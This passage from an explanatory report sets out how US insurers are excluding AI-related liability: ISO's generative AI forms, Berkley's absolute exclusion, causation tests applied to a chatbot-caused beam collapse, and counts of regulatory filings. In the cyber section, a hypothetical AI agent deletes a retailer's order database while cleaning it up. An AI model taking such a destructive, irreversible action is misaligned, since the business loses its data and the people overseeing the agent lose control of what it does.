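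Insurers still won some cases after these decisions. In the California Court of Appeal's *American Cas. Co. of Reading, Pa. v. Miller* (2008), a furniture-stripping business released methylene chloride, a solvent, into a public sewer and seriously injured a worker there. The court applied *MacKinnon* and found for the insurer because an ordinary customer would regard putting solvent in a sewer as pollution. Other states never adopted the narrow reading. Call & Jensen's *The Absolute Pollution Exclusion* describes courts that disagreed about the clause and about whether that disagreement was itself evidence of ambiguity. The law firm adds that a number of states had surprisingly little legal authority on the clause, and California's highest court did not rule on it until 2003. The AI forms could also take a long time to acquire a settled meaning.

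The comparison with pollution exclusions helps policyholders most when an insurer reads the definition of generative AI too broadly. A court that refused to call every irritant a pollutant might also refuse to call every output of a trained model a "response". It could ask what an ordinary business owner understands generative AI to be, and decide that a spam filter or a bottle scanner is not generative AI.

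The pollution cases are much less useful when a chatbot was plainly involved and the only question is causation. *Koloms* and *MacKinnon* narrowed the meaning of pollution but not of "arising out of". The judges could point to words in the pollution clause that suggest environmental harm, such as "discharge" and "dispersal", and the AI forms have no equivalent. The history of the AI forms is also less helpful. Judges could say that insurers wrote the pollution clause to avoid paying for toxic waste and then used it against leaking furnaces, but an insurer that refuses to pay for a chatbot's mistake is using the AI exclusion for the purpose Verisk gave it.

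### One beam, one chatbot, one engineer

A contractor designs and builds a storage mezzanine in a warehouse. One of its employees asks a chatbot to size a steel beam. The chatbot's calculation uses a floor load of 50 pounds per square foot, which is normal for offices, but this storage floor needs 125. The contractor's staff engineer reads the calculation and approves it without noticing the error. A year later the tenant fills the floor with boxes, the beam fails, and two of the tenant's workers are hurt. The workers' injury claims and the tenant's claim for damaged stock settle for $850,000, after $120,000 in legal costs.

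Without an AI exclusion, the CGL policy would normally pay the $970,000, though not the cost of replacing the contractor's own faulty beam. (Many contractors' policies also exclude engineering services, but this example assumes that this one does not.) The chatbot meets CG 40 47's definition of generative AI, so if that endorsement is attached, coverage depends on whether the collapse arose out of the chatbot.

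The insurer would argue that if the chatbot had not given a wrong figure, the beam would have been bigger and nobody would have been hurt. The engineer failed to catch the mistake but did not create it. Gallagher uses almost the same example, a structural failure after staff approved an AI-assisted drawing, and warns that an insurer may deny the claim despite the human review.

The contractor has a reasonable reply in New York. The victim in *Mount Vernon* had to prove an assault to win her case, whereas the injured workers only have to prove that the beam was too small. They would have the same claim if the employee had made the mistake by hand. On this view, the negligent act is approving an unsafe beam, and the chatbot is part of the history of the accident. No court has decided whether that distinction works. The insurer would say that the beam was undersized because of the chatbot's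 error, which satisfies a but-for test even if a person could have made the same error without a chatbot.

The contractor's position is worse in Texas, where an exclusion applies if both causes were necessary for the loss, as the wrong figure and the careless approval were for the collapse. The Supreme Court of Texas also took a strict view of what counts as an independent cause in a case about stolen gold coins. A thief paid a coin dealer with fraudulent checks and then persuaded the shipping company to redirect the parcels. The dealer's insurance excluded losses that followed from handing over goods in exchange for such checks. The dealer blamed the shipper, but the court held that the shipper's alleged mistake was not an independent cause. An engineer who approves a chatbot's error seems similar to the shipper, so the approval may not count as an independent cause either.

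California law gives the contractor a better argument for coverage, but probably not a winning one. The contractor would argue that the engineer's carelessness was a separate proximate cause, as filing the trigger was. The insurer would compare it to the wife's failure to watch the child, which seems closer, because a careless approval causes harm only if the calculation is wrong.

Other defects in the mezzanine could change the outcome. Suppose investigators also find that the contractor's crew left bolts loose at one end of the beam. The table gives the likely results for the duty to pay damages, predicted from the older cases because no court has applied these tests to an AI form.

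| What caused the collapse | New York | Texas | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's error, which the engineer missed | Probably no cover | Probably no cover | Probably no cover, but more room to argue |
| The chatbot's error and the loose bolts, each necessary | Probably no cover | No cover | Probably cover |
| Loose bolts that would have brought the floor down anyway | Probably cover | Cover | Cover |
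| A wrong load that the employee typed in, which the chatbot used correctly | Probably cover | Probably cover | Probably cover |

The typing mistake may be the most common kind of error in practice. If the employee wrongly told the chatbot that the floor was for offices, a calculator or a printed table would have produced the same undersized beam from the same input. The accident would have happened without generative AI, so the insurer's argument fails even under its own but-for test. The contractor would need the chat record to show this, which is a good reason to keep it.

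If the sagging beam cracked the tenant's walls before the contractor's policy had the exclusion, an earlier occurrence policy might pay for that damage. Policyholder Pulse recommends checking old policies for this reason, and notes that courts sometimes treat a new exclusion as a sign that the earlier wording was broader.

#### If a subcontractor used the chatbot

The exclusion may apply even if a steel subcontractor used the chatbot for the calculation and never told the contractor. Gallagher warns that CG 40 47 may apply to tools that vendors and consultants use. *Mount Vernon* supports the insurer here too, because the New York court treated the assailant's identity as irrelevant.

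The New York assault exclusion expressly applied whether or not the policyholder had committed or directed the attack. The AI form has no such phrase, so the contractor could argue that an insurer wanting to exclude strangers' use of AI should have said so. But the New York Court of Appeals treated the but-for test as enough on its own and cited the extra words only as further support, so the argument is better suited to other states.

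#### If AI only wrote the emails

If the employee instead sized the beam by hand, got it wrong, and used a chatbot only to polish emails to the tenant about delivery dates, generative AI would not have contributed to the collapse under any test. An insurer that denied this claim would be relying on the coincidence that generative AI appears in the project file.

The answer changes if an AI-suggested email contributed to the accident. Crawford describes an email program that suggests a reply with a crucial typo that the sender misses. Most people would blame the sender for not proofreading. But if the reply told the tenant that the floor could hold 125 pounds per square foot instead of 50, and the tenant loaded it accordingly, the insurer would have a serious argument that the injuries arose out of generative AI. The policyholder would again have to argue that the real cause was a human's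 failure to check.

#### If nobody can prove it

The employee may have left and the chat history may be gone, leaving only a neatly formatted page of figures. The insurer has to prove that the exclusion applies, and a suspicion that AI wrote the page should not be enough. In an ordinary civil case, it must show that it is more likely than not that AI was used and that its use was linked to the collapse. The injured workers have no reason to help, because they can win without knowing whether AI produced the figures. They may even prefer not to know, since proof of AI use could remove the insurance money that would pay them.

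This puts the contractor's defence lawyer in an awkward position, because the insurer pays the lawyer but evidence about the chatbot could leave the client without cover. In some such conflicts, California requires the insurer to pay for an independent lawyer of the client's choice. The contractor still cannot delete records after the accident or lie about them, because a court can penalize the destruction of evidence and a liability policy requires the policyholder to cooperate with its insurer.

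If the workers' suit settles without a finding about AI, the insurer and contractor may have to fight a second case over who pays. The parties in the hepatitis case were still fighting theirs more than a decade after the infections.

### Has any court ruled on an AI exclusion?

No reported decision had interpreted ISO's generative AI wording, or any other AI exclusion, by early December 2026. McMullin told Jergler in July that there was still no bellwether case showing how courts would read these clauses. In the December 7 issue of *Insurance Journal*, Lyons still treats the disputes as future ones. Saxe Doernberger & Vita's *Beyond Privacy and Regulation* lists the breadth of the generative AI exclusion among the questions courts have yet to answer. Unreported trial court orders or private arbitrations may exist, but they would not settle the law.

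The lack of rulings is unsurprising because the forms are less than a year old. An injury has to happen and lead to a claim, and the insurer has to refuse that claim, before anyone can sue over the wording. Even then, many disputes will settle because neither side wants to risk a bad precedent.

Some insurance cases involving new technology are not about AI exclusions, though they are easily mistaken for rulings on them. In February 2026, United States Liability Insurance Company asked a federal court in Nebraska to release it from defending a hotel company in a discrimination suit. The insurer had spent more than $1.5 million on the defence, according to Romero's *Insurer sues to drop $1.5 million defense over AI-generated email flood*, and accused the hotel company of overwhelming the lawyers with AI-written emails. That dispute is about the policyholder's duty to cooperate. Barnes & Thornburg's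 *Insurance Coverage for Emerging AI and Social Media Liabilities* discusses a decision on whether insurers had to defend Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The outcome depended on whether the alleged harm was an accident.

McMullin expects the first real test to come from D&O or E&O insurance, where lawsuits over what companies say about their AI are already common. Some exclusions in those policies are much broader than ISO's. They define AI differently and list more excluded conduct, so a ruling that upheld one might offer little guidance on the beam.

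## What have insurers excluded from other policies?

ISO's generative AI forms change general liability policies, but many AI lawsuits against companies fall under other policies. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* reports that the most significant recent changes are in management liability insurance, which covers claims about how a company's leaders run it. This insurance includes D&O, employment practices liability (EPL), and fiduciary liability, which protects the people who run employee benefit plans. Insurers usually write their own forms for these policies and for E&O, and some of their AI exclusions are much broader than ISO's.

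### Berkley's absolute exclusion

W.R. Berkley, a US commercial insurer, introduced the best-known of these exclusions in 2025 for its D&O, E&O and fiduciary policies. *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, by lawyers at Hunton Andrews Kurth in the National Law Review, reproduces the full text. The exclusion removes cover for any claim "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" the matters it lists in four numbered parts.

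Part 1 deals with the use, deployment or development of AI by anyone at all. It gives six examples:

- creating or spreading content with AI
- failing to notice that content from a third party came from AI
- having inadequate AI policies, procedures or training, or none
- breaching any legal duty concerning AI
- selling, supplying or using a product or service that incorporates AI
- promises or statements by a chatbot or virtual customer service agent

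Part 2 excludes claims over what the company says about AI, including its plans for the technology and its assessment of the threat from competitors. Part 3 excludes violations of laws on AI or AI disclosures. Part 4 excludes any demand from a regulator, shareholder or anyone else that the company investigate or respond to AI risks.

A business can lose cover under Part 2 without using AI. For example, a textbook publisher that uses no AI might tell investors that chatbots don't threaten its sales. If shareholders sue because students stopped buying books and the share price collapsed, their suit concerns a statement about AI.

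The chatbot example in Part 1 doesn't require the chatbot to use AI, so an insurer could apply it to a chatbot that follows a fixed script, which falls outside ISO's definition. The policyholder would reply that the chatbot is only an example of AI use, so it can't extend the exclusion to software that isn't AI. The sums at stake vary widely. Air Canada lost C$812 over its chatbot, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), but a chatbot that misquotes a price to 50,000 customers could lead to a class action.

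| | ISO's CG 40 47 | Berkley's absolute exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Systems it covers | Trained systems able to create content or responses | Machine-based systems that infer from input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions |
| Whose AI use counts | The form doesn't say | Any person's or organization's |
| Causal link | "Arising out of" | "Based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" |
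| Unproven AI use | The form doesn't mention it | An alleged use is enough |

Berkley took the first half of its definition almost word for word from the one that the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, adopted in 2023. The rest closely follows the White House's description of generative AI from the same year. Governments can use a wide definition because they can then impose duties only on the riskier systems within it, but under an insurance exclusion, a customer can lose cover because of any system that fits the definition.

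The spam filter and the bottle scanner were doubtful cases under ISO's wording, but they easily fit Berkley's definition because the filter makes predictions and the scanner makes decisions. Credit-scoring models and many route planners also fit it. ProgramBusiness' *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Draw Scrutiny as Litigation Expands* (2026) points out that such a definition can include tools that businesses have used for years.

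The word "infers" is the main limit on the definition. A spreadsheet that adds up invoices follows a formula somebody wrote, so it probably doesn't infer anything, but the line is hard to draw for more complicated software. National Law Review objects that the brokers, risk managers, claims handlers and judges who must apply the definition are not engineers. Courts resolve ambiguity against the insurer, so an unclear definition could help a policyholder whose software is a borderline case, but it would be of little help to a company whose employee used ChatGPT.

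Berkley's three causal phrases are partly redundant, at least in New York, where "based on" and "arising out of" already mean the same thing in an exclusion. The words "by any person or entity" matter more. The contractor whose subcontractor's chatbot miscalculated the beam could argue that ISO's form doesn't mention other people's use of AI, but couldn't argue this under Berkley's wording. The contractor also couldn't argue that poor supervision is a separate matter, because Berkley explicitly lists inadequate policies and training, much as ISO did in its assault exclusion but not in its AI forms.

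The word "alleged" in Berkley's exclusion also means that a plaintiff need only assert that AI was involved for the insurer to invoke it, according to CSIS. Liability insurance normally pays to defend even groundless suits, but a groundless allegation about AI could leave the policyholder to pay for its own defence. If the suit also contained allegations unrelated to AI, the policyholder could still claim a defence, though many D&O policies would let the insurer pay only part of the legal costs.

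Other insurers' exclusions vary in scope. ProgramBusiness describes narrow ones that apply only to generative AI and name products such as ChatGPT, Bard, Midjourney and DALL-E. Google renamed Bard in February 2024, so such lists go out of date quickly. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Hidden C-Suite Risk Of AI Failures* (2025) discusses a much broader sample clause for professional liability policies, under which the insurer will not defend any claim related "in whole, or in part" to any use of AI. An insurer would cite that wording against a policyholder who argued, as Partridge did about his pistol, that a covered cause also contributed to the accident.

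### Directors and officers

In *D'Agostino v. Innodata*, which ProgramBusiness lists among recent AI suits, shareholders sued a data company over its statements about its AI capabilities. Lawyers call exaggerating such capabilities "AI washing". A D&O policy would normally pay to defend such a suit and contribute to a settlement, although most policies stop paying if a court's final ruling finds deliberate fraud.

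Part 2 of Berkley's exclusion would remove that cover. Part 1 alone might not, because AI-washing suits often allege that the company used less AI than it advertised. National Law Review predicts that insurers will use the exclusion first against these shareholder suits.

The exclusion could apply even to a company that doesn't use AI. Shareholders can sue directors for neglecting a technology that competitors adopted, and a D&O insurer could argue that this claim arises out of the company's statements about its AI plans or out of the competitors' use of AI.

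### Errors and omissions

Maschke and colleagues give the example of a negligence claim against a firm whose AI tool missed a clause when reviewing a contract, which lost a client money. An absolute exclusion would remove the E&O cover the firm bought for its professional mistakes.

The example about third-party content in Berkley's Part 1 could exclude a claim even if nobody at the insured firm used AI. Suppose an accounting firm checks a client's books for a bank that is considering a loan, and doesn't notice that the client used an image generator to fake $400,000 of supplier invoices. The bank lends the money, loses it and sues the firm. The firm would probably have no cover, because the claim concerns a failure to detect somebody else's AI content. If the client had faked the invoices with a photocopier, the firm's E&O policy would normally cover the claim.

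Insurers can also narrow an E&O policy without adding a labelled exclusion. Fenwick warns that changes may appear in definitions, the main form or the application questions. For example, a policy that covers mistakes in "professional services" might define those services as work by the firm's employees. Chubb tells buyers to check whether an AI-generated error falls within their policy's definition. Fenwick adds that even an endorsement granting AI cover can narrow a policy if it lists the AI losses the insurer will pay for, because the list suggests that other AI losses aren't covered.

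### Fiduciary liability

Fiduciary liability insurance mostly covers claims about how pensions and health plans are managed. If a company's retirement committee used an AI service to choose funds for employees' savings, and the employees sued over the funds' excessive fees, fiduciary cover would ordinarily pay for the defence. Berkley's exclusion would give the insurer a strong reason to refuse, because the claim concerns a service that incorporates AI.

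The committee could reply that it would have picked the same funds without the service. This argument may work if the employees complain only about the fees, but it's much weaker if they criticize the committee in their court papers for trusting the software.

The policy's name causes some confusion. Maschke and colleagues mention an allegation that a board breached its fiduciary duty by failing to oversee AI risks. Directors do owe fiduciary duties to their company, but that claim would normally fall under the D&O policy because it doesn't involve a benefit plan.

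### Employment practices

Employment practices liability (EPL) policies cover claims of discrimination, harassment and wrongful dismissal. *Mobley v. Workday*, the leading suit over AI in hiring, is a proposed class action alleging that Workday's screening software rejected applicants for being older, disabled or of a particular race. *AI exclusions split the EPL market as hiring bias litigation advances* (Snape, 2026) reports that a federal judge let important parts of the case go ahead in June 2026. Workday denies that its tools discriminate or make hiring decisions.

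Workday supplied the software, so its position differs from that of an employer that uses it. If a rejected applicant sued the employer, the claim would normally come under the employer's EPL policy. ISO's exclusions wouldn't affect that claim because they change a different policy, and software that only ranks applicants may not be generative AI anyway. An absolute exclusion with Berkley's definition would apply, because a ranking is a prediction or a recommendation.

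Lucas Roberts, a management liability broker at Burns & Wilcox, told Snape that an insurer with an absolute exclusion could refuse to cover a discrimination claim as soon as the claimant alleged that AI played a part. The employer might then have to pay for its own lawyer even if it had a good defence, such as proof that a manager read every application.

Roberts put these exclusions at closer to 10% of the EPL market. That is one broker's estimate, and brokers at Burns & Wilcox may see unusual wording more often than others because the firm places many risks that ordinary insurers turn down. Consistent with Roberts's estimate, Chris Williams, who manages EPL products at Travelers, said the vast majority of EPL policies treat discrimination by AI and by people alike, and would cover a claim of AI discrimination unless they contained a specific AI exclusion.

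Roberts said the exclusion usually appears in the common terms of a management liability package, which apply to every type of cover. An employer who reads only the EPL section could therefore miss it. The same clause could also remove D&O, E&O and fiduciary cover.

### Umbrella and excess

Large companies often buy D&O insurance as a "tower", with a primary policy at the bottom and excess policies from other insurers above it. Each excess insurer can add its own endorsements to the terms it takes from the primary policy, so an absolute exclusion in one layer can leave a gap in the middle of a company's cover.

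Suppose a company has a $5 million primary policy, a $5 million first excess policy and a $10 million second excess policy. Only the first excess policy has an absolute AI exclusion. The company settles an AI-washing suit for $18 million. The primary insurer pays $5 million and the first excess insurer pays nothing, so the company must pay the next $5 million itself. The second excess insurer pays the remaining $8 million if its policy allows the company to make that payment. If the policy instead requires the insurers below it to pay, as some excess policies do, the company could have to pay $13 million of the $18 million.

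An umbrella policy may cover some claims that the policy beneath it does not, after the business pays a fixed amount itself. If a restaurant's CGL policy has CG 40 47 but its umbrella policy doesn't mention AI, the umbrella insurer could have to pay for an injury that the primary insurer excluded. An umbrella insurer that doesn't want that risk needs its own AI exclusion. Fenwick warns that exclusions can accumulate across policies until no policy covers an entire AI loss.

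### What did the largest insurers ask regulators for?

Much of the public alarm about AI exclusions comes from two news reports about insurers' filings. According to PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks*, the *Financial Times* reported on November 23, 2025 that AIG, Great American and Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude liabilities from businesses' use of AI tools such as chatbots and agents.

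The three insurers' positions differed. CSIS reports that Berkley's proposed wording applied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI and products or services that incorporate it. This matches Berkley's absolute exclusion. When Jergler wrote about that exclusion in July 2026, Berkley could not be reached for comment.

In its filing, AIG described generative AI as a "wide-ranging technology" and predicted that the potential for claims would probably grow. But AIG said it had no current plans to use its exclusion, according to CSIS, so it had obtained only the option to use it. CSIS lists Great American among the insurers filing exclusions but does not quote the exclusion's wording or a response from the company, so there is little public evidence of its intentions.

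The Information published the second report, *Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb Win Approval to Drop AI Insurance Coverage*, on April 23, 2026. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers had asked to exclude AI-related damages from general liability policies, and state regulators had approved most of the requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. These requests concerned general liability, so they are not evidence that the three companies had adopted an exclusion like Berkley's for D&O or E&O.

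The headline also makes the approvals sound more final than they were, because an approved form has no effect until an insurer attaches it to a policy. CSIS says the requests came from subsidiaries of large insurers. This matters particularly for Berkshire Hathaway, which owns many insurance companies, because one subsidiary may have an approved exclusion that another lacks. A business therefore needs to check which company issued its policy.

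PYMNTS quotes no response from any of the three, but Chubb and Travelers have commented on related subjects. An April 2026 guide from Chubb's European business calls AI a "multiplier of existing insured perils" and says buyers should not treat it as a separate niche. Nick Studer of Marsh used a similar idea to argue against broad exclusions. Chubb's view is still consistent with wanting the option to exclude AI, because a multiplier makes familiar losses more expensive. Williams's comments for Travelers were about EPL policies and don't explain the company's general liability filings.

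### Why did cyber insurers confirm cover?

Cyber policies pay for losses such as data breaches, extortion and, in some cases, computer outages. Alexandra Bretschneider, who leads the cyber practice at the brokerage Johnson Kendall Johnson, told Davis (*AI exclusions are creeping into insurance*) that a few cyber insurers had added AI exclusions, but most had moved toward confirming coverage. Some had added endorsements to make clear that they still intended to cover losses set in motion by an attacker using AI.

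The difference makes sense because E&O and EPL insurers mostly worry about mistakes by the AI their own customers use, while the cyber endorsements deal with criminals' use of AI. Customers buy cyber policies for protection from criminals, who now use AI to write convincing emails and imitate voices, so a policy that excluded AI-assisted attacks would be hard to sell. The exclusion would also be hard to apply, since a victim seldom knows how an attacker wrote an email.

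Bretschneider saw no value in covering a company fooled by a human but not one fooled by a deepfake. In either case, she said, the insurer will want to know how the company verifies who is on the other end of the line.

That reasoning doesn't protect a company whose loss falls under another policy. Chubb expects crime insurance, which covers theft and fraud, to be the main policy for a payment that staff make because of a deepfake. Cyber insurance may also apply if somebody broke into the company's systems. CSIS cites a $25 million deepfake loss at the engineering firm Arup. But Bretschneider said that broad AI exclusions were also appearing in crime policies. If such an exclusion applied to AI use by anyone, it would apply to the thief's use too. A company could then find that its loss falls under a crime policy that excludes deepfakes, even though its cyber policy confirms cover for them.

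Some cyber insurers were also moving to cap AI losses, PYMNTS reported, citing the *Financial Times*. An insurer can confirm AI cover and cap it in the same endorsement. For example, a $5 million cyber policy might pay only $250,000 for a loss involving AI.

The hardest cases involve a company's own AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Saini reports that agents sometimes cause disruption by using access that a company gave them, and that it is unclear whether policies cover this disruption. Suppose a retailer gives an agent the password to its order database, and the agent deletes the database while cleaning it up. An endorsement about AI attackers wouldn't help, because there was no attacker. The insurer might also argue that the access was authorized, because the retailer supplied the password. The retailer would have a better claim if its policy also covered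 "system failure", meaning an accidental breakdown not caused by an intruder.

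## How widely have the exclusions spread?

By the end of July 2026, insurers had filed generative AI exclusions with regulators in nearly every US state. These filings are easy to misread, but they are the best public evidence of how far the exclusions have spread, because nobody appears to have published a count of the policies that contain them.

An exclusion form is published, filed and permitted before an underwriter, who decides which customers to insure and on what terms, attaches it to a policy. Each figure on adoption measures only one of these steps.

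The two totals in this table come from Trades Coverage, the insurance marketplace, as Rosanes reported them in August.

| Step | Best available figure | What the figure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Three ISO forms for general liability | Whether any insurer wants them |
| Filing | 4,078 state-level records by July 31, 2026 | Whether the state allows the form |
| Permission | 2,369 of those records in force | Whether the insurer uses the form |
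| Attachment | No published figure | How many customers have lost cover |

Insurers have good reasons to file a form without using it. Big “I” calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool". An insurer may file a batch of exclusions to prepare for new risks, then apply one only to its riskiest customers or only after a legal problem arises.

Filings can also understate how many insurers are able to use the exclusion. Many insurers authorize Verisk to file ISO's forms for them. Once a state accepts Verisk's filing, those insurers may be able to attach the CG 40 47 exclusion to every policy they sell there without a filing under their own names.

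### Who counted the filings, and how?

Congress left insurance regulation to the states in the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, so filing requirements differ from state to state. Most filings go through SERFF, an electronic system the NAIC introduced in 1998. ZestyAI, an analytics company, says the filings are public but often too large and inconsistently structured to review by hand at scale. Two firms that search the same filings can reach different totals without either making a mistake.

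Trades Coverage searched SERFF and I-File, Florida's separate system. It found no generative AI exclusions in mid-2025 and 4,078 records a year later. Of these, 3,955 (97%) were in the types of insurance that contractors and small businesses commonly buy: CGL, umbrella and excess, businessowners, commercial package and E&O policies. Because the search covered only admitted insurers, it missed the surplus lines market. It would probably also miss the changes to definitions and application questions that Fenwick warns about, since nobody labels those as AI exclusions.

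Counting filings by company and state is a poor way to measure how many customers an exclusion could affect. Suppose an insurance group owns four companies, files the same exclusion for each of them in 45 states, and then decides not to use it. The count would be 180, although no customer had lost cover. If a single insurer in Ohio filed once and attached the exclusion to all 8,000 of its policies, the count would rise by only one.

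CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. Its list of active filers includes Tokio Marine and Fairfax Financial, as well as Berkley, AIG, Chubb and others named in news reports. If 60 insurers had produced all 4,078 records in Trades Coverage's count, they would have averaged 68 each. The comparison is rough because that count includes filings from 2025, but it suggests that a fairly small number of insurers have been filing in many states. The US has more than 2,000 property and casualty insurance companies, although many belong to the same groups.

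Monthly filings peaked at 413 in February, the month after ISO's forms took effect. The later fall is weak evidence that insurers lost interest, because an insurer with permission to use a form doesn't need to file it again every month. Filings would slow once the most eager insurers had filed.

Big “I” describes a webinar in which staff from Insuraviews, a company that turns regulatory filings into searchable data, analysed more than 40,000 forms of all kinds that insurers filed between January 1 and April 21, 2026, including 13,000 in January alone. About 15,000 (38%) were exclusions, roughly twice the number that extended cover. Besides AI, the exclusions concerned war, cyber incidents, human trafficking and PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals that accounted for 554 of them.

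Seven insurers accounted for more than 60% of the generative AI exclusions that Insuraviews found, and Liberty Mutual and AXA accounted for almost 28%. The presenters thought this suggested "coordinated form development and ISO influence" more than independent invention by many insurers. A few large groups could therefore have produced most of the growth in filings while most insurers filed none. Even so, a group the size of Liberty Mutual could change the cover of a great many businesses by itself.

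#### Are umbrella insurers moving first?

About 40% of the generative AI exclusions that insurers filed were for umbrella and excess policies. Insuraviews' presenters concluded that insurers were protecting their highest layers of cover first and that exclusions would soon spread to the primary policies underneath.

The company's table of filings by type of insurance weakens that conclusion. It lists about 13,900 exclusions on all subjects, of which 5,498, also 40%, are for umbrella and excess policies. These policies therefore seem to account for about the same share of AI exclusions as of exclusions in general, and the AI figure alone doesn't show that insurers especially fear very large AI claims.

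The same table lists 2,389 exclusions for CGL policies, but Insuraviews was counting exclusions on every subject. Trades Coverage's similar figure, 2,369, is for generative AI exclusions in several types of policy.

Umbrella insurers may still find it easier to attach an exclusion once they have permission. In its 2026 market update, the broker Lockton expected general liability prices to rise by up to 5% at renewal, with no increase for the best risks, and umbrella and excess prices to rise by 5% to 10%. Lockton also said insurers were competing aggressively for good new liability business. In those conditions, a CGL insurer that adds an unpopular exclusion risks losing the customer to a rival that doesn't. That risk is lower for an umbrella insurer whose customers are already accepting higher prices.

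### Is the exclusion on thousands of policies?

Rosanes (2026) made the boldest claim about adoption in a September headline, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*. The article supports the claim with the 2,369 records that Trades Coverage found in force.

The words "in force" probably caused the confusion. A policy in force currently covers a customer, while a filing in force is one the insurer may now use, even if it never has. The 2,369 records also include umbrella, businessowners and E&O forms, so fewer than 2,369 are for CGL policies. Some records may contain an insurer's own wording instead of ISO's.

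The headline could still be true, since thousands of businesses would have CG 40 47 if one large insurer had attached it to a tenth of its small business policies. But 2,369 records would be equally consistent with 200,000 affected policies and with a few hundred.

The same article describes adoption as having "moved quickly", because Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had each filed to adopt ISO's forms or their own equivalents by April. However, a filing only seeks permission to use an exclusion, and at least one of the five insurers, AIG, had no plans to use its exclusion in customers' policies.

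Other reports similarly overstate the evidence. Recamara's October headline described exclusions as "spreading through commercial policies", but the article's summary said only that the forms were available. In July, an opinion piece by LaPorte (2026), *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?*, began by saying that insurers "in all 50 states" had won approval to exclude AI. In a count for another month, Trades Coverage found exclusions in 49 states and the District of Columbia, but none in Minnesota.

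A Minnesota business could still face an AI exclusion, even though Trades Coverage's data shows none in the state. Surplus lines insurers can exclude AI without appearing in that data, and an admitted insurer could file an exclusion at any time. The data also doesn't show whether Minnesota's regulator objected to the exclusions or insurers hadn't sought approval for them.

PYMNTS repeats a law firm's estimate that ISO forms underlie about 82% of US property and casualty policies. An ISO exclusion could spread that far if every insurer that uses ISO's wording chose to attach it. The 82% figure has sometimes appeared alongside the 80% figure for regulators' approvals, which measures something else.

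### What happened to the 95% forecast?

Before ISO's forms took effect, George Lewin-Smith, a co-founder of Testudo, told Big “I”, "We believe that 95% of carriers will immediately employ these exclusions." Testudo was about to start selling insurance for generative AI claims, so it could expect more customers if more insurers excluded AI. Verisk's staff, who had drafted the exclusions, also predicted that insurers would adopt them quickly, but gave no percentage.

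Three months after the forms took effect, brokers described much slower adoption. John Farley of the broker Gallagher told Lerner (*Insurers, brokers adjust as AI exclusions emerge*) that "a few carriers" were starting to adopt ISO's exclusions and that the market was "just at the very beginning". Greg Eskins of Marsh thought insurers had been restrained about making drastic changes, whether to exclude AI or to cover it expressly.

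Some insurers doubted that they needed to change much. Kara Higginbotham, who heads professional liability and cyber insurance at Zurich North America, told Lerner that amending a policy for AI was unnecessary in most cases. Some insurers had added endorsements to clarify what they meant to cover, and many were still weighing the benefits and risks of broader changes.

Farley, Eskins and Higginbotham all work in cyber insurance, so none of them was describing CGL policies that they underwrite. Farley's comment is the most useful of the three because it was specifically about ISO's general liability exclusions. April was also early to judge how widely the exclusions had spread, because many policies had not yet come up for renewal.

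Later reports suggest some growth, but nothing close to 95%. According to the Australian trade article *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*, Gallagher has since said that the exclusions have started to appear in CGL policies. This is better evidence of actual use than filings are, though Gallagher gave no figure. According to the headline of Rosanes's September article about the think-tank report, most insurers were still silent on AI. In December, Lyons described insurers as still deciding how much AI risk to keep and how much to exclude.

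The forecast was therefore wrong about "immediately" and probably far too high for 2026 as a whole, though it could look better in a few years. Alana McMullin, the Lathrop GPM lawyer, told Jergler in July that adoption would likely follow the rise in filings and that, based on history, some version of an AI exclusion would spread rapidly through most types of insurance. McMullin also thought some insurers might charge extra for AI risks instead of excluding them, and that customers could influence the outcome through their purchases and renewal negotiations.

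### Has anyone surveyed the policies themselves?

A survey of issued policies would answer most of this question, but none seems to exist. Joseph Lam of Verisk, who helped write the forms, told Jergler in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Verisk knows which forms it has published and filed, but they are optional, and each insurer decides whether to attach them to a policy.

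The available surveys asked people for their views. *AI-related claims emerge, policy wordings yet to change* (Souter, 2026) describes a Gallagher survey of businesses and insurance professionals around the world, which found that most policy wordings did not specifically address AI. Gallagher published the survey on February 23, less than two months after ISO's forms took effect, so the answers would mostly have reflected policies from 2025, when insurers could not yet have used those forms. The survey also covered several countries and types of insurance, so it can't be used to calculate how common the exclusions are in American CGL policies.

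The broker WTW (also known as Willis) reached a similar view a few months later. Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* (2026) describes a report in which WTW's research network warned that businesses were accumulating AI exposure under general liability, cyber, D&O and other policies that often didn't mention AI. Insurance Business' *AI adoption is outpacing governance frameworks, Willis warns* divides insurers mainly into those that still rely on silent wording and those that are introducing express AI cover while asking customers harder questions about how they control AI. These accounts suggest that silent wording remained common in mid-2026, but they don't show how common it was.

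The closest figure to an adoption rate is Lucas Roberts's 10% estimate for absolute exclusions in employment practices insurance, which is little help in estimating how widely insurers use CG 40 47.

A survey of how common the exclusions are wouldn't be difficult to design. Every policy has a list of the forms attached to it, and a large broker holds thousands of these lists. The broker could take a random sample of CGL policies that began in 2026 and count how many include CG 40 47, CG 40 48 or an insurer's own exclusion. The survey should report separate figures for admitted and surplus lines insurers, and for different industries, since an insurer may exclude AI for software companies and engineers but not for restaurants. The first full year of renewals under ISO's forms ends in December 2026, so brokers and insurers will soon have the data.

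### How do states review an exclusion?

States mainly use one of two systems. Under prior approval, the regulator must approve a form before an insurer can use it, although in many states the form counts as approved if the regulator misses a deadline. Under file-and-use, the insurer can start using a form after filing it, or after a set period, unless the regulator objects. Many states apply lighter rules to insurance for large businesses, which they expect to have their own brokers and lawyers.

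These deadlines give insurers another reason to file early. Big "I" explains that an insurer may want to file in a state that reviews filings slowly long before it is ready to use the form. Insurers rushed to file in early 2026 partly to prepare for later renewals.

According to Insuraviews' presenters, regulators who rejected AI exclusions gave four main reasons:

- The exclusion was too broad.
- It defined generative AI badly or not at all.
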